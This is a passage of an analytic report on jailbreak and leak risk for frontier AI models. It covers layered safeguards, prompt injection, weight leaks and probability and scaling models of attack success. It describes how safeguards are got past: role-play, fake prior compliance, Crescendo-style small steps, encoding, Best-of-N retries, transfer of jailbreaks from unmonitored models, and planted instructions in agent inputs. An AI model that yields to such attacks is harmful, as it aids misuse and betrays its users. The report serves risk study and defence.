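# Jailbreak and leak risk for frontier AI models: the effects of capability, robustness and adoption

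## What jailbreaks and model leaks are

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers and governments worry most about help with cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model leak occurs when people gain access to a model that its developer never offered them, or obtain a copy of the model itself.

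Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, account checks, monitoring and bans. Three quantities affect how likely a jailbreak is and how much harm it could do. Capability is what the model can do without safeguards. Robustness is how much time, money or skill it takes to get past the safeguards. Adoption is how many people and systems use the model, and so how many could attack it.

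### The path of a request

A served model is one that outsiders can query through an app or a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. A user might ask such a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists four layers of protection against such misuse for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Other companies also use layered protections. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, covers measures inside the model and in the system around it.

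Access controls apply first. Each request comes from an account, and the developer can reserve some models for known organisations and close accounts used to break its rules. However, a banned person can return under a new account. ASIS International, citing the Associated Press, described a ChatGPT user banned by OpenAI who opened a second account and kept talking with the chatbot in the lead-up to a violent attack.

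The text of the request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that blocks requests it scores as dangerous. Attackers try to disguise what they are asking for. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, catalogues 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, 17 of which change the form of the content, for instance by encoding text or turning it into an image. Developers can compensate by blocking more than they strictly need to, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that shifts the classifier's score only slightly then lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that ordinary users have harmless requests refused.

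If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself should refuse it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as questions about producing biological weapons, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that models with extensive safety training remain vulnerable. Kumari, in *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, attributes this weakness to a conflict between training models to refuse requests and training them to follow instructions. Attackers exploit the conflict by presenting a request as role-play, by filling the conversation with invented examples of earlier compliance, or by approaching the goal in small steps. Microsoft researchers described a small-steps technique, Crescendo, in 2024 and said it could bypass safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. The same prompt can also produce different answers on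 different runs, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again.

Another classifier can check the answer before the user sees all of it. Some systems also screen the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI is developing classifiers that read the model's internal signals and can cut off an answer midway. An output filter can still miss harmful content in an unfamiliar form, or a series of answers that look harmless individually.

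In offline monitoring, the developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse, then closes accounts or updates the classifiers. Anthropic requires that customer data for Fable 5 be available for 30 days, partly for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Monitoring limits how long a technique stays useful, but it cannot take back an answer already given, so it may not deter an attacker who needs only one.

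Combining layers of protection makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed. When Anthropic added its first generation of classifiers to an unguarded model, the attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that worked) fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. When the company offered rewards for breaking the system, participants still found one jailbreak that worked across many queries.

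*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the governance research institute GovAI, includes training data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Filtering lowers the model's capability instead of restricting its use, a difference that matters once a model has leaked.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

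A narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Breadth matters partly because serious harm usually takes several steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but be refused on the next.

Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin. It says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were minor, including the one that led the US government to suspend the model that month. The company had an obvious interest in classifying them that way.

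How many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal depends on the definition. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards, with no numerical threshold. A technique that worked on 60% of requests would not meet FAR.AI's definition but would still be a serious problem, so a statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little without the definition used.

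Prompt injection is a different attack, in which hostile text from a third party redirects the model. It matters most for agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page where someone has planted instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is normally the victim of a prompt injection and may never learn of the attack.

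Writers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduces a scoring system for jailbreaks, treats them as synonyms. The techniques overlap. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes give the output of tools more authority than a user's own words, which both malicious users and malicious strangers can exploit. But a good result on a test of one is little evidence of a good result on the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, keeps separate benchmarks for misuse safeguards and prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026 that, in the prompt injection tests, attackers compromised the best model 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and the worst 94.3% of the time. From here on, this report uses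 "jailbreak" only for an attack by a user.

### How capability, robustness and adoption affect risk

The more capable a model is, the more an attacker can gain by jailbreaking it. Anthropic writes that the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos 5 model make it "uniquely attractive" to malicious actors, and more attractive targets should draw more effort. The attacker's gain is called uplift, meaning how much further the model takes them than the tools they already have. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals can already buy that service, so a jailbroken model that only matches it provides no uplift. Uplift can therefore shrink as the alternatives improve, even if the model stays the same. Some jailbreaks also reduce the model's performance, an effect called the jailbreak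 tax, so the attacker gets less than its full capability.

Greater capability may also make a model harder to jailbreak, because a stronger model may detect a disguised request that a weaker one would miss. But the stronger model may be vulnerable to requests written in a code that the weaker one could not follow. Without testing, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Greater robustness should lower risk by making attacks slower, more expensive or dependent on rarer skills. FAR.AI measures robustness as the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own toolkit, and its estimates varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. How safely a model behaves in ordinary use is a poor guide to its robustness. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all scored worse under jailbreak attack than in their normal safety ratings.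 *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model's robustness can also change with its operating state, so a single test under default conditions may miss weaknesses.

Attack success rates also need careful reading because their denominators vary, and a model could look safe on one measure and weak on another. A per-attempt rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, while a rate within 15 attacks counts a success if any of the 15 works. FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold is a share of harmful requests.

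Wider adoption should raise risk because more people might attack the model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one user in a million wanted to misuse it seriously, that would still be hundreds of people, and any of them could share a working technique with the rest. Strict safeguards also have a greater downside when a model has many users, since every false alarm affects a paying customer.

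Risk should rise with capability and adoption and fall with robustness, and a probability formula can express this in numbers. But the three factors are related, because developers tend to spend more on protecting the models they consider most dangerous. In the month before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards. A highly capable, widely used model may therefore be harder to jailbreak than a lesser one, and comparing the two would not isolate the effect of capability or adoption. Timm and colleagues also point out that someone refused by one model can try another, so strong safeguards on a popular model may shift some misuse to other models.

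### How a leak differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak bypasses the safeguards of a service that the developer still controls. The attacker gets answers the safeguards were meant to block, but the developer can study the attack, change the classifiers, ban the account or withdraw the model. Kumari notes that a successful jailbreak does not in itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data.

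A leak takes access to a model, or the model itself, out of the developer's control. In an access leak, unauthorised people can query the model on someone else's machines. In a weight leak, they have a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they can run and alter it themselves. Even an unserved model, one not offered to the public because it is still in training, in internal use or shelved, can leak. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights for download, has not leaked, but its users can also run and alter it. People sometimes also call it a leak when a chatbot reveals its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gave it, but this is much less serious, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

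A hypothetical model, Heron, is at first available only to its developer's staff. The developer keeps one version without refusal training to measure what the model can do, and leaves the classifiers off so that they don't interfere with the tests. Heron has the fewest safeguards against misuse at this stage, but the public is protected because few people can use it. When the developer serves Heron to the public, it adds refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring because anyone might then use the model.

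Suppose Heron then leaks. If an intruder uses a stolen staff login, this is an access leak, and the intruder faces only the safeguards that apply to that login, which may have none if it leads to the test version. The developer can still cut off access once it notices. An intruder who copies the weights faces no classifier or account check, because those ran on the developer's machines. The copy keeps its refusal training, but further training can weaken or remove it, and the developer cannot update the copy.

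| Safeguard on Heron | Internal | Served | Access leak | Weight leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Missing from the test version | Present | Depends on the version reached | Present at first, but removable |
| Classifiers | Off | On | Only if they lie on the intruder's route | None |
| Account checks and monitoring | Staff logins and logs | Customer accounts | The developer can cut off access once it notices | None |
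| Filtered training data | In effect | In effect | In effect | In effect, unless the holder teaches the model what is missing |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they have the same capability in the sense used here. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. An outsider who gained access to Mythos 5 would therefore have roughly what a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would provide, without having to find one.

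### Why "will anyone ever jailbreak it?" is the wrong question

Nearly every served model can be jailbroken. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them got a model to break its rules. Even the most resistant model failed on 0.3% of attempts. Gray Swan's contests include prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, and a single break may be trivial, so these rates don't measure dangerous misuse. But they suggest that any served model is unlikely to resist every attacker. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

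Almost any model can be jailbroken, so knowing that a particular model can be tells us little about whether a teenager could do it in an afternoon or a skilled team would need months. It is more useful to ask how soon a jailbreak will come, at what cost, by whom and for what gain. Only 1,179 of Gray Swan's contestants, about a quarter, managed any break, so skill or persistence evidently matters, though it may not take much of either. In spring 2026, investigators for the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, they got past the safeguards of all four and had viable attack plans in under 12 hours.

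How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on what it lets someone do that other tools don't. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum may matter less than one that takes a specialist months to develop, if the first yields only what a search engine would and the second unlocks something no other tool can do. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring.

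## Calculating the chance that a served model is jailbroken

Estimating how soon someone will jailbreak a served model requires combining capability, robustness and adoption in one calculation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that comes close to this. It estimates expected harm per year from what an AI assistant can do, how long people need to get past its safeguards and how many people attempt misuse. Calculating the chance of at least one jailbreak requires a different, simpler formula.

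### From jailbreaking time to yearly harm

Clymer and colleagues built their model for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who works for more than two weeks towards causing large-scale harm counts as one attempt. If K is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one, the yearly risk is

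R = K · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of the time novices invest, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries, including those who give up early.

A capable model without safeguards raises p(t), because the same amount of work gets a novice further. Safeguards then add time. To find out how much, the developer pays a red team, a group authorised to attack the system, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many each member obtains over time. If a novice makes Q requests per day on an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

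p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose a novice using an unguarded model would have a 10% chance of success after 20 days, and safeguards add 40 days of jailbreaking to get the same requests answered. The novice would then need 60 days to reach a 10% chance, and many people would give up before that. The model's uplift is the yearly risk with the guarded model minus the yearly risk with no model.

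Constantly banning the red team's accounts would interrupt its search, so the developer instead tells team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

Adoption affects both K and E(r), the latter because a larger pool of users may find and share jailbreaks that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent and assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They accept that some of their assumptions are false and call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

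*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler calculation for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success causes, then scales the result according to how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public API access, is lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. On the paper's central estimates, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

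Those figures are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers and most other inputs themselves, as illustrations, and set the benefits of defensive AI to zero. All the dollar amounts also scale with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The risk model also can't show how much a developer would gain by improving robustness to jailbreaks alone. Its success probability is the chance that a cyberattack works, which depends mainly on capability. In a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 6. Resistance to jailbreaks enters only through the release multiplier, which also covers identity checks, stolen accounts and the security of the weights.

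### A formula for the chance of at least one jailbreak

The chance of a jailbreak can be worked out from standard probability theory. The formula below is an illustration, and its inputs are not estimates for any real model. The expected number of successful jailbreaks in a given period is

λ = U · a · n · q

where U is the number of users, a is the share of them who attack, n is the number of attempts each attacker makes, and q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − q) multiplied by itself once for each attempt. When q is small, this is very close to e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−λ).

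If a model has 100 million users and 1 in 100,000 of them attack it in a month, it has 1,000 attackers. If each makes 1,000 attempts, there are a million attempts. With a success rate of one in a million, λ is 1, and the chance of at least one jailbreak that month is 63%. The chance is below 100% because an average of one success includes some months with several and some with none.

| Change to the example | λ | Chance of at least one success |
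|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% |
| Twice as many users | 2 | 86% |
| Half the success rate per attempt | 0.5 | 39% |
| One hundredth of the success rate per attempt | 0.01 | 1% |
| Ten times as many attackers | 10 | Above 99.99% |

To reduce the monthly chance from 63% to 1%, q must improve a hundredfold, and a hundredfold increase in attempts would cancel that improvement. When λ is much above 3, the chance is too close to 100% to distinguish between models, so the expected wait until the first success is more informative. That wait averages a month when λ is 1 per month and about three days when λ is 10.

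The value of q depends heavily on what counts as a success. In Gray Swan's public contest, the most resistant model broke its rules on 0.3% of attempts, which is 3,000 times the example's rate of one in a million. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, working for days rather than months, obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5. One in a million would therefore be far too low if any harmful answer counted as a success. It might be reasonable for something rarer, such as finding a universal jailbreak, but it is not a measured value.

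The figure of 1,000 attempts per attacker is easier to defend. Gray Swan's 4,508 contestants averaged about 1,260 attempts each. But they were volunteers in a contest, whereas an attacker on a commercial service risks losing their account long before the thousandth attempt.

Capability affects both a and q. It raises a by making the model a more attractive target, including to people who had no use for weaker ones. A model is also more attractive when jailbreaking it causes little loss of performance (the jailbreak tax), and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that this loss shrinks as models improve. The effect on q is harder to predict. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes recent gains in robustness mainly to developers' effort and investment, which suggests that capability alone won't lower q much.

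Robustness affects both q and n. Better classifiers lower q, the chance that an attempt works, while bans, identity checks and usage limits lower n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. The cost of finding a jailbreak reflects both, and the number of jailbreaks an attacker can expect to find is roughly their budget divided by that cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a more than hundredfold range in this cost, which would mean a similar range in λ for equally popular models.

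Attackers can also trade q against n. For the same money, a cheap tool that writes mediocre jailbreaks may find a better jailbreak than an expensive tool, because it can make more attempts.

AI can affect more than an attack's success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The inputs were tentative, but the result is a reason to let capability change several terms in the calculation at once.

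### Shared weaknesses and published techniques

The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, so that one failure gives no information about the next attempt. Real attackers all face the same model and classifiers, so any weakness in the safeguards is there for all of them. Without such a weakness, a million attempts may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a weakness that would lead to an average of ten successes a month, and that without it every attempt fails. The average λ is still 1, but the chance of at least one jailbreak in a month is now only about 10%, because jailbreaks happen only if the model has the weakness. Uncertainty about λ always lowers the chance of at least one success for a given average, because the curve 1 − e^(−λ) flattens as λ rises.

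The shared weakness makes a month with no successes more likely, but it also makes successes come in clusters. With independent attempts and λ equal to 1, the chance of five or more successes in a month is about 0.4%. With the shared weakness, it is nearly 10%, even though the expected number of successes is the same. A developer worried about a single jailbreak would therefore prefer the shared weakness, while one worried about many people misusing the model at the same time would prefer independence.

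How much a month without a jailbreak should lower the estimated risk also depends on whether λ is known. If λ is known to be 1, such a month happens 37% of the time and gives no reason to expect fewer jailbreaks next month. But if the only danger is a weakness that may or may not exist, and that would produce ten successes a month if it did, a month without a jailbreak is very strong evidence that the weakness does not exist.

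Gray Swan's contest provides a rough check on the assumption that attempts are independent. Contestants succeeded in 2.8% of all attempts. If every attempt had that chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who made the average number would be practically certain to. But only about a quarter of contestants succeeded at all. Many may have tried a few times and left, or a skilled minority may have produced most of the successes. We can't tell which from the totals, but in either case, using the same n and q for everyone describes the attackers poorly.

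Independence matters just as much for tasks that take several steps. In a simple model from Anthropic, an attacker must complete a series of steps, each with a 95% chance of success with full help from the AI and a 5% chance with little or none. Over ten steps, an attacker with an unguarded AI would succeed about 60% of the time. Anthropic assumes that each step on a guarded AI needs its own jailbreak, independent of the others. With an even chance of getting each one, the attacker would succeed about 0.1% of the time. But if there were an even chance that a single universal jailbreak worked on every step, the attacker would succeed about 30% of the time. The AI would answer the same share of requests on average, but the risk would be about 300 times higher.

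Publication makes attempts even less independent. In the earlier example, suppose an attacker posts a working technique halfway through the month, and it raises everyone's q from one in a million to one in a thousand. The remaining 500,000 attempts would then produce about 500 successes on average instead of 0.5. If the developer fixed the weakness after three days, the number would be about 100. The calculation should therefore include the speed of the fix, which the basic formula omits. A published technique may also raise the value of a, since people who couldn't devise a jailbreak can copy one.

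Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar event, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes the effect of all safeguards. With their example settings, the yearly rate of harm took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices still needed a long time to complete their attempts. A developer that could respond within one month would have had time to restrict access. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of misuse attempts. A widely shared technique would probably attract more people to attempt misuse, which would shorten the three months, and harms that take only days to carry out could occur before the developer responded.

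A jailbreak developed on one model can also work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity*, found that whether it carries over depends on how strong it is against the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Training the original model on the target's answers first made jailbreaks carry over more often. An attacker can therefore do much of the work on a model that nobody monitors and then make only a few attempts on the served one. A developer that counts only the attempts in its own logs would underestimate the effort that has gone into jailbreaking its model.

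Some attackers may also hold a working jailbreak back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, sets out a toy model of this choice. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, as developers improve their safeguards or other people discover it. Meanwhile, what an attacker can gain from it grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which happens every τ months. Waiting Δ months is then worth

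2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if that is negative. The post takes τ to be 4.3 months, from measurements by the research nonprofit METR of how long a task AI models can complete. A jailbreak with a half-life of three months is then best used almost at once. With a half-life of six months, the attacker should wait more than four months, and with a half-life of a year, about 13.

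The model leaves out many things that would affect a real attacker's decisions, such as an urgent need for money. The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but cites no recorded case. If some groups are doing so, a month with no observed jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation above implies, and successful jailbreaks could cluster soon after a more capable model is released.

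### How success grows with repeated attempts

The formula also treats q as the same for every harmful request, but tests of repeated attempts contradict this. An attack that succeeds on 1% of single attempts across 100 harmful requests might work every time on one request and never on the other 99, or it might work 1% of the time on each. After 1,000 attempts at each request, it would have succeeded on only one request in the first case and on practically all 100 in the second. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so it can't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve.

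Hughes and colleagues studied persistence in 2024 with a technique called Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to a request and keeps sending variants until one works. In this line of research, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They reported that it followed a power law,

−log(attack success rate) ≈ c · N^(−b)

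where c and b depend on the model, the attack and the method of judging answers. Once most requests have fallen, the left side is roughly the share that remains unbroken. If b is 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth. This is much slower than the exponential decline that would occur if all requests were equally hard, in which case each extra attempt would remove the same proportion of those remaining. The slow decline comes from the mixture. Easy requests fall early, and later attempts go mostly into hard ones.

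Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to predict the results of large attacks from small ones. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of yielding to a single attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they derive

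attack success rate at N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

The constant C depends on the overall shape of the distribution, and α is smaller when more requests are very hard to break. A smaller α means slower growth.

To forecast the share of requests an attack will break within N attempts, a tester makes a smaller number of attempts, n, at every request, counts the successes for each, and fits a beta distribution to the counts. The version that worked best in most of the reported tests then multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α, where α comes from the fitted distribution, to estimate the share still unbroken after N. For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 84% broken.

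Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result at 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. Either figure would be accurate enough for most purposes. In simulations, 50 attempts per request recovered the underlying distribution almost as well as 1,000 did, so the method needs few attempts. However, the forecast reaches only ten times the number of attempts observed, and the fitted numbers apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge tested. The forecast may not hold if attackers make different requests.

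Their experiments also showed why rankings based on one attempt are unreliable. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text worked less often on a single attempt than a more sophisticated attack called ADV-LLM. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes had succeeded on more requests, so a developer that tested only single attempts would have underestimated them.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success can grow faster than a power law. They added specially optimised strings of text to harmful requests and sampled many answers to each. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after k samples is approximately

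C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

When attacks are weak or absent, μ is zero and only the power law remains, but stronger attacks make μ positive, and the exponential part eventually dominates. If ν is 0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 samples cuts the unbroken share by a factor of about three under the power law alone. A μ of only 0.01 would cut it by a further factor of about 8,000.

The change from a power law to exponential behavior depends on the requests least likely to produce a harmful answer. If the chance is practically zero for some requests, the attack success rate rises slowly with repeated sampling. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, the share that has not yet produced one falls exponentially as samples increase. Halder and colleagues saw this faster pattern clearly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. A stronger OpenAI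 model stayed close to the power law under attack, so the exponential pattern may matter less for frontier models, at least until someone finds a stronger attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) questions both patterns. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. Each harmful request has a basic barrier to an unsafe answer, and each random change to its wording adds a barrier of random height. Five numbers describe how these barriers vary for a given AI model. Very hard requests turn out to be rarer than a power law implies, so the exponent b should rise steadily as the number of attempts grows.

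Tests on 400 harmful requests agreed with this. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. When Biroli fitted his model to at most 100 attempts per request and predicted the results up to 10,000, his estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one AI model and 1.9 on another. The difference is small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the drifting exponent was consistently more accurate.

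Biroli also has a more mundane explanation for the exponential crossover. A test set is finite, so it has a hardest request. Once all the other requests have almost certainly succeeded, the curve shows only the chance that the hardest one has not, which declines exponentially. He checked this by drawing smaller groups from his 400 requests. Each group's curve followed the general pattern until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger groups. An exponential curve might therefore reflect the size of the test set rather than a real change in how the model fails.

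This explains the crossover in Biroli's data, but may not explain the one Halder and colleagues saw. They used strings optimised to break the language model, and Biroli says his model does not describe attacks refined over many rounds. His experiments also covered only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Most of the experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which users of a served model cannot do. A smaller test that changed characters in the text instead gave the same general structure.

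The main automated judge also marked many harmless answers as jailbreaks. In a human check of 500 answers, only 14% of those it had marked were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those marked by a stricter judge. Biroli repeated the main extrapolations with stricter labels and they held up well, so the drifting exponent probably isn't an artefact of the first judge. But the absolute success rates in his paper are a poor measure of real harm.

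In his model, two AI models with the same average barrier can differ in how much the barriers vary between requests. The one with more variation is easier to break in a few attempts, because some of its requests are poorly protected, but harder to break completely. A developer that fixes only the requests that fail quickly could therefore report a large gain on a single-attempt test but a much smaller one against persistent attackers.

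All three accounts mean that n and q should not simply be multiplied when attackers retry the same request many times. It is better to use S(n), the measured or forecast chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in n attempts, and calculate

λ = U · a · S(n)

which gives the expected number of successful attackers. With 1,000 attackers and an S(1,000) of 0.1%, λ is again 1. This corrects for differences between requests, but not for weaknesses that attackers share. It also leaves out bans and fixes that take effect between attempts, which none of the scaling laws includes.

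### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer can test thousands of requests before release, but users may send billions a day afterwards, so a test in which no jailbreak succeeds is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could easily still be one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 successes in a million attempts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) aims to get more information from the same test by estimating the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. This is called the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but a test that sends it once will most likely record a pass. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation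 probabilities, so the method aims to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries than the developer tested.

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From 1,000 queries, a developer can measure how the probabilities grow between the riskiest 1% and the riskiest 0.1%, and extend that growth to the riskiest 0.001%, the level to expect from the worst of 100,000 queries.

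The extended line also gives the chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier calculation, except that each attempt has its own success rate. When all the probabilities are small, the result is almost equal to 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is now the sum of the individual probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single query is likely to work, so a developer can't rule out a jailbreak just because every known attack has a low success rate.

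They tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using another AI model to write 100,000 queries for each. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in a deployment of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predicted risks were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model.

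A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts were off by far more. The average error across all the combinations was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale). The method still did better than a simpler one that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest. It also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but not to support a precise claim such as "one success per million attempts".

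Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, because a developer can calculate that directly from the model without generating text. The same information in different words did not count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term in each. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the term more than half the time. This test is closer to a real jailbreak, though an answer can contain a key term without being useful to an attacker.

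The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble those in the test. This assumption will fail if attackers learn from their failures or someone publishes a new technique, and either would tend to make the true risk higher than the forecast. In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would have cost too much.

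Feng and colleagues' method predicts what happens when attackers make more attempts at a known set of requests, while Jones and colleagues predict what happens when users send more queries of a known kind. A developer would want both forecasts, since a popular model attracts new queries as well as persistent attackers.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning sign and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. The method would then depend less on the original test set, but it would still miss a jailbreak that an attacker had developed on another model and not yet used.

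## Experiments on capability and jailbreaks

As AI models become more capable, the risk from jailbreaks can change in three ways. Attackers get better tools, because one model can write jailbreaks for another. In the formula for λ, this raises q, the chance that an attempt works. The target may also get better at recognising disguised requests, which lowers q. Finally, an attacker who succeeds gets help from a stronger model, though the jailbreak may reduce its performance. The capability that remains mainly affects the harm from each success. Researchers have measured all three effects, but rarely on the same models or with the same attacks.

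### Jailbreaks written by other models

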